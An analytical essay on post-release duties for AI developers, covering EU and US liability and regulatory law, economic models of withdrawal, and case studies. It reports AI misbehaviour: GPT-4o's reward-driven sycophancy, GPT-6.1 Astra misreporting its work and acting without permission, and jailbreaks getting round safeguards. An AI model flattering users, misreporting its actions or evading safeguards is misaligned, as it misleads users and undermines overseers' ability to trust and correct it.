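Under the 1985 directive, the state-of-the-art defence depended on what anyone could have discovered when the product went into circulation. The new wording covers knowledge at that time "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". The "or" will probably cause trouble, because a developer could argue that it needs to prove the defence for only one of these times. It could then defeat the August patient's claim by showing that nobody could have found the dosage flaw by 1 March.

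One recital repeats the "or", but another mentions only the period of control. If that period is what counts, the developer has to show that the flaw was still undiscoverable when the patient took the dose, which it cannot do for August because of the pharmacists' message. The April patient would probably still lose. But if the wrong doses were visible in the developer's logs by April, a court might decide that the flaw was discoverable, even though nobody at the company had noticed it. The developer would then be liable for failing to read its logs, which would give it a reason to spend money on monitoring from the first day.

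Claimants will also find it easier to prove their case. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the pharmacists' message. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. In a case too technical for the claimant to prove fully, the claimant only has to show that a defect or its causal role is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions. It cannot use its terms of service to limit its liability to injured people, so Ball's plan to settle liability by contract would not work in Europe for these harms.

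### The harms and models it leaves out

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised damage to psychological health, damage to property or the loss of private data. They cannot claim for purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. The directive also excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. A freelance designer could claim for a home computer that a faulty AI agent ruined, but not for the clients' files on it.

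These gaps matter for AI agents, which are more likely to lose money or delete records than to injure anyone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the customer. It also notes that the directive makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for harm to people but not for lost money. Other national laws may still allow claims for lost money.

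The recitals also exclude information and the content of digital files from the definition of a product. A developer might argue that a wrong dose is only information, like a misprint in a medical textbook. But the defect is probably in the software that produced the dose, and the directive expressly covers AI systems. No court has yet decided this under the new rules.

The exemption for free and open-source software depends on whether the developer supplies it commercially. Uploading a model to a public repository is not commercial in itself, and a non-profit group's software will usually be exempt. A developer loses the exemption if it charges for the model or takes users' personal data in exchange for it, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A person or company that substantially modifies someone else's model and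 then supplies it commercially becomes the manufacturer of the modified version.

### Uneven progress in the member states

A directive takes effect through national laws, so a patient's rights depend partly on where the patient lives. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The law firm found that by about August another twelve countries had drafts and seven had taken first steps. It knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

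Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and it was published on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Januschewsky, an Austrian who is about to launch an app, thinks the directive matters more to small software firms than the EU's AI Act does. Austria's government had not formally proposed its own bill by 4 December.

National laws will also differ on liability for undiscoverable flaws. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) found in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that Croatia, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and several other countries are keeping the state-of-the-art defence. Finland has never had it, and its draft law leaves it out. If a Finnish court heard the April patient's claim, the developer could not plead that nobody had been able to find the flaw. Other countries can remove the defence only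 for specific categories of product, and only if they can justify the removal in the public interest. Whether a government could treat AI models as such a category is untested.

### The split over a separate AI law

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law for AI, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people bring claims based on fault, including claims that product liability does not cover. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify European law.

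On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament from the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed in a debate over whether to bring back the withdrawn AI liability rules. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, nobody calls it innovative, and the manufacturer pays. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act. The Parliament did not vote on the matter.

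The division does not follow party lines exactly. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute names Axel Voss, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, among those who see gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's work on technology, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough.

Some of the incidents behind the debate happened while companies were testing their agents, before commercial release. A duty that begins at release would not have applied to them, which is one reason van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development. The Product Liability Directive also excludes business losses, so a company has no claim under it when an agent damages its systems.

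### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In the United States, the most detailed proposal for a continuing duty is the model bill from the Future of Life Institute. It would classify powerful general-purpose models as products under state law and their developers as manufacturers. In deciding whether a model is defective, a court would consider whether people could understand, direct and override it "as designed, released, and maintained". Because this test covers how the model is maintained, it would extend past the release date.

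The court would also have to consider how the developer monitored the model after release and received reports of harm, whether it investigated those reports promptly and then corrected or withdrew the model, and whether it retested the model after a significant change. It would judge all of this by the best practice known "at the time of the conduct in question". For the August patient, the relevant conduct is what the developer did in June and July.

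A court would weigh these factors, and failing to meet one would not automatically make the developer liable. The bill also leaves each state's existing rules on defects in place, which could be a problem in a state such as Pennsylvania, where a claimant has to show that the product was defective when it left the maker. A developer there could argue that poor monitoring after release cannot have made the model defective when it was released. The legislature would do better to state explicitly that a model can become defective after release.

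Developers would have to keep records for at least six years after release, including logs of the model's behaviour, test results and incident reports. If a developer could not produce the records for the relevant period, the court could draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing records would have counted against the developer. This is a sensible way to discourage companies from avoiding written records. However, the logs may contain users' private conversations, and a developer worried about the inference would keep more of them than it needed to.

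The bill would cover any harm that occurs after it takes effect, even if the developer released the model years earlier. That is harsh if the law is judging the old design, since the company can no longer change what it did then, but much easier to defend if the complaint is about how the company is running the model now.

### Whether the duty ever ends

Manufacturers have long complained that a duty after sale has no clear end. Commentators quoted by Law Journal Newsletters (2003) called post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty". The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought it unreasonable to make manufacturers of household goods trace owners and warn them every year for 35 years. In the Kansas case, Hutchinson Wil-Rich argued that such duties would punish companies for making durable machines, because a cultivator that wore out quickly would expose its maker to fewer claims.

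The Supreme Court of Kansas has held that drug companies must warn doctors about side effects for as long as they market a drug. The same rule would suit a hosted chatbot, since the developer could end the duty by turning the model off. The EU directive sets a firm limit of ten years from the date a product goes on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the period, but an ordinary update does not.

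The argument about durability still has some force. A developer that had to monitor every old version might retire versions sooner, and businesses that had built services on them would have to rebuild. Some old versions should be retired, but the rebuilding is a real cost. The economist Kathryn Spier and others have used formal models to study a separate question, whether the chance to fix a model later makes a developer less careful before release.

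Supporters are less able to say what the duty requires while it lasts. "Reasonable" monitoring is hard for an insurer to price, and two juries could disagree about whether a week was too long to leave a flaw in place. The lists of factors in Kansas and Iowa help a little. Legislators could help more by setting deadlines for answering reports of serious harm, as the RISE Act does for updating documents.

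The objection is strongest for open-weight models, because the developer cannot turn them off. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a developer would usually remain responsible for changes it should have known the release would make possible, such as the removal of safeguards. The bill sets no end date for that responsibility, although a state's own time limits on lawsuits might. A continuing duty that required much more of such a developer than a warning and a corrected version would in effect penalize it for publishing the weights.

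## The case for duties owed to a regulator after release

A continuing duty helps the August patient only if that patient sues. The patient has to work out that the chatbot caused the overdose, find a lawyer and wait for a trial that might take place in 2028. If the developer doesn't fix the flaw before then, the chatbot will poison about ten more people every month. Supporters of the third position want a public authority that learns of the flaw in June and can order a patch the same month.

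Lawsuits also work poorly when harm is spread thinly across many people. Suppose a chatbot misstates a tax allowance and costs 200,000 people $60 each. The total is $12 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $60. Lawsuits work poorly for very large harms too, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. A developer worth $20 billion stands to lose the same amount whether an accident does $20 billion of damage or $500 billion.

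According to Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, liability falls short in the economist Steven Shavell's 1984 model only because some companies cannot pay and some victims do not sue. Otherwise lawsuits have an advantage over regulation, since a company that expects to pay for harm will use what it privately knows about its own risks, which a regulator may never learn.

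Even a successful claim usually ends in a payment, not a repair. The Kansas court in the cultivator case and section 11 of the Restatement both leave repair orders mostly to government. That arrangement protects the public only if some agency has the power to issue them.

An authority can also combine reports. If the chatbot causes one overdose in Lyon and another in Kraków, each hospital sees only one unusual case, but an authority that receives both reports may notice the pattern. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives this as the first purpose of incident reporting, calling it an early warning system.

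Some evidence suggests that developers need outside pressure. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who drew up a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They think better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. This supports outside pressure of some kind, but it doesn't show that a regulator would apply it better than a court.

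### Sharkey's proposal to combine review and lawsuits

Sharkey wants an arrangement for AI similar to American drug law, with both close review before release and product liability suits afterwards. Under drug law, the FDA reviews a medicine before anyone can sell it, the company must monitor it and update the label afterwards, and patients can still sue.

Lawsuits and regulation are meant to improve each other. A lawsuit, or the fear of one, leads the company to study a danger more closely. The company reports what it learns to the regulator, which can then impose new requirements. The US Supreme Court has described drug regulation this way, noting that the FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that manufacturers know more about their own products than the agency does. Until legislators know enough to write good rules for AI, Sharkey would rely on lawsuits to produce the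 information they need.

The first half of the proposal would be hard to copy exactly for AI. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) puts the average time from early testing to FDA approval at twelve years for drugs, while AI developers release several versions a year. A reviewer might examine only major new models and leave the updates to monitoring. That would make the second half of the proposal more important, but lawsuits are a slow way to collect information about a product that changes every few weeks. Duties to report directly to the regulator would be faster, and the European Union has chosen this approach.

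### What the EU's AI Act requires after release

The AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on the "provider", the company that puts an AI system or model on the market. The strictest rules cover high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams, helps banks refuse loans or assists in robotic surgery. The provider of a high-risk system is often a deployer in the sense used here, such as a recruitment company that builds a CV sorter on somebody else's model.

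Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as the system exists, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements.

The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happen. The European Commission's *Article 73* allows at most 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days if the incident is a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The national authority then has 7 days to take appropriate measures, and it must tell the Commission about every serious incident immediately.

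Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could hide the causes. A developer that usually patches overnight would therefore have to notify them first and keep a copy of the flawed version. Neither step should take long for a hosted model.

Finally, under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has "reason to consider" that its system breaches the Act must immediately bring it into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and must inform deployers. This duty applies even if nobody has been harmed and no official has asked the provider to act.

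The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, has delayed much of this. According to an annotated edition of the Act, Article 20 applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The same edition lists 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. But the reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules for those systems start later, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027. The Omnibus also replaced a planned mandatory template for monitoring with guidance, which the Commission must issue by 2 September 2027.

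The rules cover high-risk systems already on the market when they start only if someone significantly modifies those systems, as the European Commission explained before the Omnibus changed the dates. Companies therefore don't have to rebuild old products, but they have a reason to release early and then change as little as possible.

### General-purpose models and the power to withdraw them

The dosage chatbot is probably not a high-risk system, because its developer did not sell it for medical use. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these are roughly the models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

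Under Article 55, in force since August 2025, the developer of such a model must test it for dangerous behavior, protect it against theft, and assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from its use. It must also report serious incidents and possible corrections "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Its *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101 of the Act, a developer that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

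These powers don't fit the dosage flaw well. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the Union, and ten poisonings a month might not qualify. The clause on withdrawal has only the general test that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the law makes it easier for the Commission to ask the developer to withdraw the chatbot than to fix it. A court would probably object to that, and in practice the threat of withdrawal might be enough to get the developer to patch the flaw. Still, the law would be better if it let the Commission ask for a patch when a model is injuring people.

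### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 is short, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. The Code is voluntary. Developers that follow it can use it to show compliance, and those that do not must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means.

The Code sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. If the pharmacists' message at the start of June mentions a patient seriously harmed by the chatbot, the developer has until about the middle of the month to report it.

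Commitment 8 of the Code comes closest to requiring a developer to spend money on safety. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work. The developer must then give those people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. What counts as appropriate is open to dispute, but an official can ask how many engineers read incident reports and how much computing power they have. Those questions are easier to answer than whether the company took reasonable care.

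### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. California's SB 53 came first, and the other two are similar, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois law the first state law to require annual independent audits.

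| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers |
| What they must report or publish | Safety framework; critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Safety framework; critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |
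| Power to order a patch or withdrawal | No specific power | No specific power | Probably none |

California's maximum fine is $1 million for each violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, so the fines matter less than the publicity that would come with them.

The reports would also not cover the dosage flaw. In California, critical safety incidents include the theft of a model that leads to a death and harm from a "catastrophic" risk. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in certain ways, such as through help with a biological weapon. A chatbot that poisons ten people a month would not count, even after a year. These laws deal with the very large harms that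 lawsuits handle badly, and leave ordinary harms to the courts.

### Federal proposals in the autumn of 2026

In September, the Senate majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar tried to agree on a national law. Stan reported that their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. A company could challenge that decision in federal court. The law would also override state AI laws. The reported terms do not mention a power to recall a model already in use.

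By 29 September, Senate talks on AI safety had reached a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On the same day, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. It commits the companies to internal controls, teams dedicated to oversight, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A regulator might reasonably require similar measures, but the accord involves no regulator. A company that breaks its promises may be embarrassed and may have misled its customers, but the accord gives no official the power to order it to patch anything.

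The *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), by Lau, Frame and colleagues, describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress that month. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Officials could block a model only by persuading a federal court that a disaster was foreseeable and imminent. The disaster would have to be large enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cost $1 billion, and it would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

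The draft would override some state laws, including SB 53. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Anthropic answered that it would revise the language on state laws and reconsider the thresholds.

The Anthropic draft would not cover the dosage flaw either, and apparently neither would the Senate one. Most American proposals for a regulator concern disasters. If legislators also want someone to deal with ordinary injuries after release, they will have to give an agency a broader job or rely on lawsuits.

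### When approval, withdrawal or liability works best

Henry and colleagues use a mathematical model to compare liability, a regulator's power to order withdrawal, and authorisation, which combines that power with a requirement for approval before release. In the model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Before release, the company can pay for tests that gradually change everyone's estimate of the chance that the product is good. After release, people's use of the product provides more evidence.

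An ideal planner would set three cut-offs on that estimate. Before release, it would give up testing if the estimate fell below the lowest cut-off and release the product once the estimate rose above the highest. After release, it would withdraw the product if the estimate fell below the middle one. Without regulation, the company would release the product immediately and never withdraw it, because it earns the same amount whether the product is good or bad.

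Suppose a chatbot is worth $10 million a month to society if it is good and costs society $20 million a month if it is bad. The developer earns $4 million a month either way. Looking only at the next month, society should keep the chatbot running as long as the chance that it is good is above two-thirds. (The model's true cut-off is lower, because keeping the chatbot running also produces information.)

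If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it gains $4 million a month if the chatbot is good and loses $20 million if it is bad, so it withdraws the chatbot when the chance that it is good falls below five-sixths. At a chance of 75%, it would remove a chatbot that society should keep. Setting damages at half the harm would correct the withdrawal decision. But the developer would then have only 40% as much at stake as society, so it would give up too easily on testing doubtful products and release promising ones too early.

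Liability therefore works best when the company captures nearly all the benefits of a good product. If it captures all of them, making it pay for the full harm is enough. If other people receive a modest share, the best policy combines approval, withdrawal and some liability. If they receive a large share, as with a vaccine that also protects people who haven't had it, the best policy in the model is lenient regulation with no liability.

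That last result bears on a legal dispute over whether a regulator's approval should protect a company from lawsuits. The Supreme Court decided in 2008 that approval protected the makers of certain medical devices, and in 2009 that it did not protect a drug maker sued over its label. Sharkey would let people sue over an approved model, and Henry and colleagues would agree only if the benefits to others are fairly small. Nobody has measured those benefits for chatbots. Free users may get a great deal that the developer can't charge for, but strangers also bear some of the harm.

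In the model, a withdrawal order and a lawsuit can also have different effects before release, even if they remove the product at the same moment. The order costs the company only its future revenue, while damages also make it pay for the time a bad product spent on the market. Companies therefore persist longer with testing under withdrawal orders. They may release sooner or later than under liability, and the paper's introduction and formal analysis are inconsistent about which happens when testing is cheap.

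The model's assumptions that bad news does not reduce the company's revenue and that the evidence is public fit AI badly. The developer of a hosted chatbot sees the conversations and complaints first, and a regulator cannot order a withdrawal on evidence it doesn't have. The regulator in the model would need reporting duties like those in Article 73 before it could do its job.

### When a regulator should promise not to look again

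Companies often ask for certainty once a regulator has approved an activity. Ottaviani and Wickelgren study when they should get it. In their model, a regulator decides whether to allow an activity without knowing if it will do good or harm. If the company goes ahead, everyone learns which it does, and the regulator can then order it to stop. Stopping costs money, so the regulator orders it only when the future harm would be greater than that cost.

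Suppose a new AI model has an even chance of being worth $10 million a year to society or costing it $6 million a year. The model will last two years, and its developer will earn $1 million in each. Withdrawing it after the first year would cost the developer $4 million in refunds and broken contracts. If the model turns out badly, the regulator will withdraw it, since the $4 million cost of withdrawal is less than the $6 million cost to society of a second year. The developer therefore expects to lose half a million dollars on average and never releases the model.

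If the regulator promises not to look again, the developer releases the model, and society gains $4 million on average. This is better than making no promise, even though it means tolerating a bad model for an extra year. If the regulator instead kept the power to withdraw the model and helped with the developer's costs, the average gain would rise to $5 million. Ottaviani and Wickelgren also consider a promise to withdraw only the worst products, but they think outsiders would find it hard to check.

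The case for promising a developer that the regulator won't review a model again after release depends on withdrawal being expensive. If withdrawal cost $1 million instead of $4 million, the developer would release the model without the promise. Withdrawing a hosted model can be cheap, particularly if a rollback is available, so its developer can rarely justify asking for the promise. When withdrawal is cheap, a regulator can even reasonably allow a model that looks slightly harmful on average, because use will show whether it is. That would be reckless if the model could cause a catastrophe in its first year. Nobody can take back an open-weight model, so the regulator has to decide before release.

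A company can also deliberately make withdrawal harder. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook made a break-up harder by integrating its platform with WhatsApp. An AI developer might encourage hospitals and ministries to build their services on a particular version, so that any official who wanted to withdraw it would face an outcry. This is a reason to review important models before release, and perhaps to require developers to keep a tested older version ready.

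A regulator that promises not to review a product again after approval gives up some benefits. In some versions of Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, a company behaves better after approval because it wants to avoid a reversal. They interpret WhatsApp's limits on forwarding messages as an attempt to win regulators' goodwill for this reason. Their model assumes that the company faces no lawsuits, so its chilling effect comes entirely from the regulator. Adding liability would probably make that effect stronger.

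Under the AI Act, if a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This gives the developer some certainty and the public a commitment that the Commission can enforce.

### Whether officials would know enough

One objection is that regulators understand these models less well than the people who build them, so an inspector might order a patch that makes a model worse, or accept one that doesn't work. Governments can hire outside experts, as Article 92 allows, and in September California passed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. But the evaluators will often depend on developers for access and information.

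How hard it is to check a fix depends on the flaw. An official can check the dosage patch by asking the chatbot for doses of the two drugs in many long conversations and having a pharmacist mark the answers. Judging whether a developer had stopped an agent from evading its monitors would be much harder. For flaws like that, a sensible regulator would order the developer to restrict the model until the developer produced convincing evidence of a fix, and would leave the choice of method to the engineers.

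Regulators can also be overwhelmed. The FDA cannot monitor 11,000 drugs closely, and the number of services built on AI models may be far larger. But only a few companies make the most advanced models, so an office that concentrated on those companies could know each one fairly well.

### Whether the industry would control its regulator

A regulator may be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it supervises. Aircraft regulation is a cautionary example. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers certify much of their own work, and Henry and colleagues cite a 2015 audit in which one manufacturer had approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. Boeing's 737 MAX was certified 394 days after its first flight, and two of the planes later crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

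Henry and colleagues treat this delegation as an example of the leniency they recommend, based on their model, for products with wide benefits. It could equally be an example of regulatory capture. Their model can't be used to distinguish the two, because it assumes the regulator wants what is best for society.

AI companies already have considerable influence over the rules. One wrote a draft of the federal law that would govern it, and six agreed with the White House on the terms of their own oversight. An agency may also reflect the views of whoever runs the government. Trump, who signed that agreement, had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" earlier the same month. Yet in October the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents and their safeguards. So a friendly administration does not rule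 out enforcement, although an investigation is a much weaker step than an order to correct a model.

Regulatory capture is the best reason to keep lawsuits alongside a regulator, as Sharkey proposes. An official who prefers to do nothing can ignore the pharmacists' report, but cannot stop the August patient from suing unless the law makes approval a defence. Publishing each report with the date the authority received it and what the authority did next would also help, because patients and journalists could see how long the authority had waited.

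## How far a deployed model can be monitored, corrected or withdrawn

A duty to correct a model is useful only to the extent that its developer can correct it. The dosage example assumed that a patch took a week, but engineers find real models less predictable to repair. The slower and more expensive correction is, the stronger the case for judging developers at release rather than imposing a continuing duty.

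### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, in one of the best-documented corrections of a deployed model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes such updates. Engineers take a model already trained on a huge amount of text and train it further on examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

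The April update to GPT‑4o added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and the other changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own. The model became sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

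Before release, the update scored well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison liked it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new version to get a feel for it, thought it seemed slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company gave more weight to the test scores and user feedback than to the testers' concerns, and released the update.

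OpenAI began sending out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it knew something was wrong. Late that night engineers removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because they wanted to keep the service stable, and ended about five days after the update began.

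Different legal rules would lead a court to examine different parts of the incident with OpenAI's sycophantic update. Noticing the fault in two days and removing it in one looks like reasonable care after release, but the decision to launch looks worse. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's published specification for its models has an entire section against sycophancy. A developer would struggle to argue that a fault was unforeseeable when it had already forbidden that fault in writing. However, a rule that applies only at release would cover the launch decision only if the update counted as a new release.

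OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let bad behavior block a launch even when it could not measure the behavior precisely. In September 2026 it cancelled the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue without asking permission. OpenAI said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The company failed to make the same decision in April 2025, but one cancellation is weak evidence of a new habit.

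### Noticing the flaw

GPT-4o's flattery was easy to notice because it appeared in ordinary conversations, of which there were millions. The dosage flaw occurs only in very long conversations about two drugs, so it would not shift any average that a developer monitors. User ratings help little, since a patient who is confidently told the wrong dose has no reason to give a thumbs-down, and users may even give flattery a thumbs-up.

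Monitoring works much better once engineers know what to look for. After the pharmacists' message, they could search their logs for the two drug names and find most of the wrong answers the same day. A way for outsiders to report problems may therefore be more useful than another automated scan, at least for rare flaws.

Monitoring does not change how the model behaves, so it does not disrupt deployers' applications. But it requires the developer to store and search conversations, which hospitals and law firms may be unable to accept. Some business customers negotiate terms under which the developer keeps no logs. Only the deployer could then see a pattern in those conversations, so the developer can hardly be at fault for missing it.

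### Instructions and filters

Changing the system prompt is the fastest correction, as OpenAI found on that Sunday night. The developer of the dosage chatbot could instruct it within hours never to give doses for the two drugs and to send people to a pharmacist. The instruction would probably help less than it should, because the flaw appears in long conversations, where models tend to follow their opening instructions less reliably. It also wouldn't reach most deployers, who write their own system prompts, so a bank's chatbot could still have the flaw.

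A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks what users type or what the model answers and blocks anything it classes as dangerous. Anthropic relied heavily on filters when it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, in June 2026. A filter has to block harmful requests, allow harmless ones, and withstand people who try to get round it. Anthropic explained that tuning a filter takes time and repeated attempts. The company therefore launched with a very broad biology filter and improved it while people were using the model. This gives quick protection, but a broad filter may also block much of what a biology teacher needs for a lesson plan.

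Anthropic also restricted Fable 5's help with building advanced language models, at first without telling the affected users. Fortune (2026) reported that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, Anthropic apologized and made the restrictions visible. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quoted the company's explanation that people can probe visible safeguards, so making them robust takes time, while invisible safeguards can be narrower and ready sooner.

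A legal duty that rewards only fast patching gives developers a reason to patch in secret. If they do, a deployer whose service suddenly gets worse can't tell whether the cause is its own code or a hidden filter. Legislators who require prompt patches should also require developers to announce them.

### Retraining and rollback

Filters and instructions leave the flaw inside the model. Retraining can remove it, but it is the slowest kind of patch and the hardest to predict. The GPT-4o update was a round of retraining meant to improve the model, and GPT-6.1 Astra got better in one respect and worse in two others. A developer that retrains its chatbot to give correct doses has to repeat all its other tests, and careful deployers have to repeat theirs. A bank that has checked its chatbot's answers to 500 common questions has to check them again, because the new version may word them differently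 or get a few wrong.

A rollback avoids most of this uncertainty, since people already know how the old version behaves, but it works only if the old version lacks the flaw. OpenAI could roll back its model because the sycophancy was new. The dosage flaw was in the chatbot from its first day, so the developer could only go back to an older and probably weaker model. Deployers also lose the newer version's other improvements.

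A deployed model's answers can get worse even when its parameters stay the same. In August 2025 a faulty upgrade to the software that runs Anthropic's models lowered the quality of some answers from Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, until the company reversed the upgrade. Willison noted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic had previously stressed that it does not change a released model's parameters without changing its version number. Deployers rely on such promises, but this one did not protect them because the parameters had not changed. A law that dated each release by its version number would also miss such faults.

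### Restricting or withdrawing a model

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release. On 12 June 2026, the company received an export control order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a companion model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models remained available.

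The government's letter did not describe the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. It had watched a demonstration in which the method exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, and it found that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company considered the order disproportionate, a view in which it had an obvious interest. The company also said that thousands of hours of testing before launch had found no jailbreak that worked broadly, but it conceded that probably no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

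*US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to that group, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available the next day, after nearly three weeks of restrictions. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement a fragile truce.

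Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that the filter also causes more false alarms on routine coding. When the filter blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, so a programmer with an innocent question may get a weaker answer rather than none.

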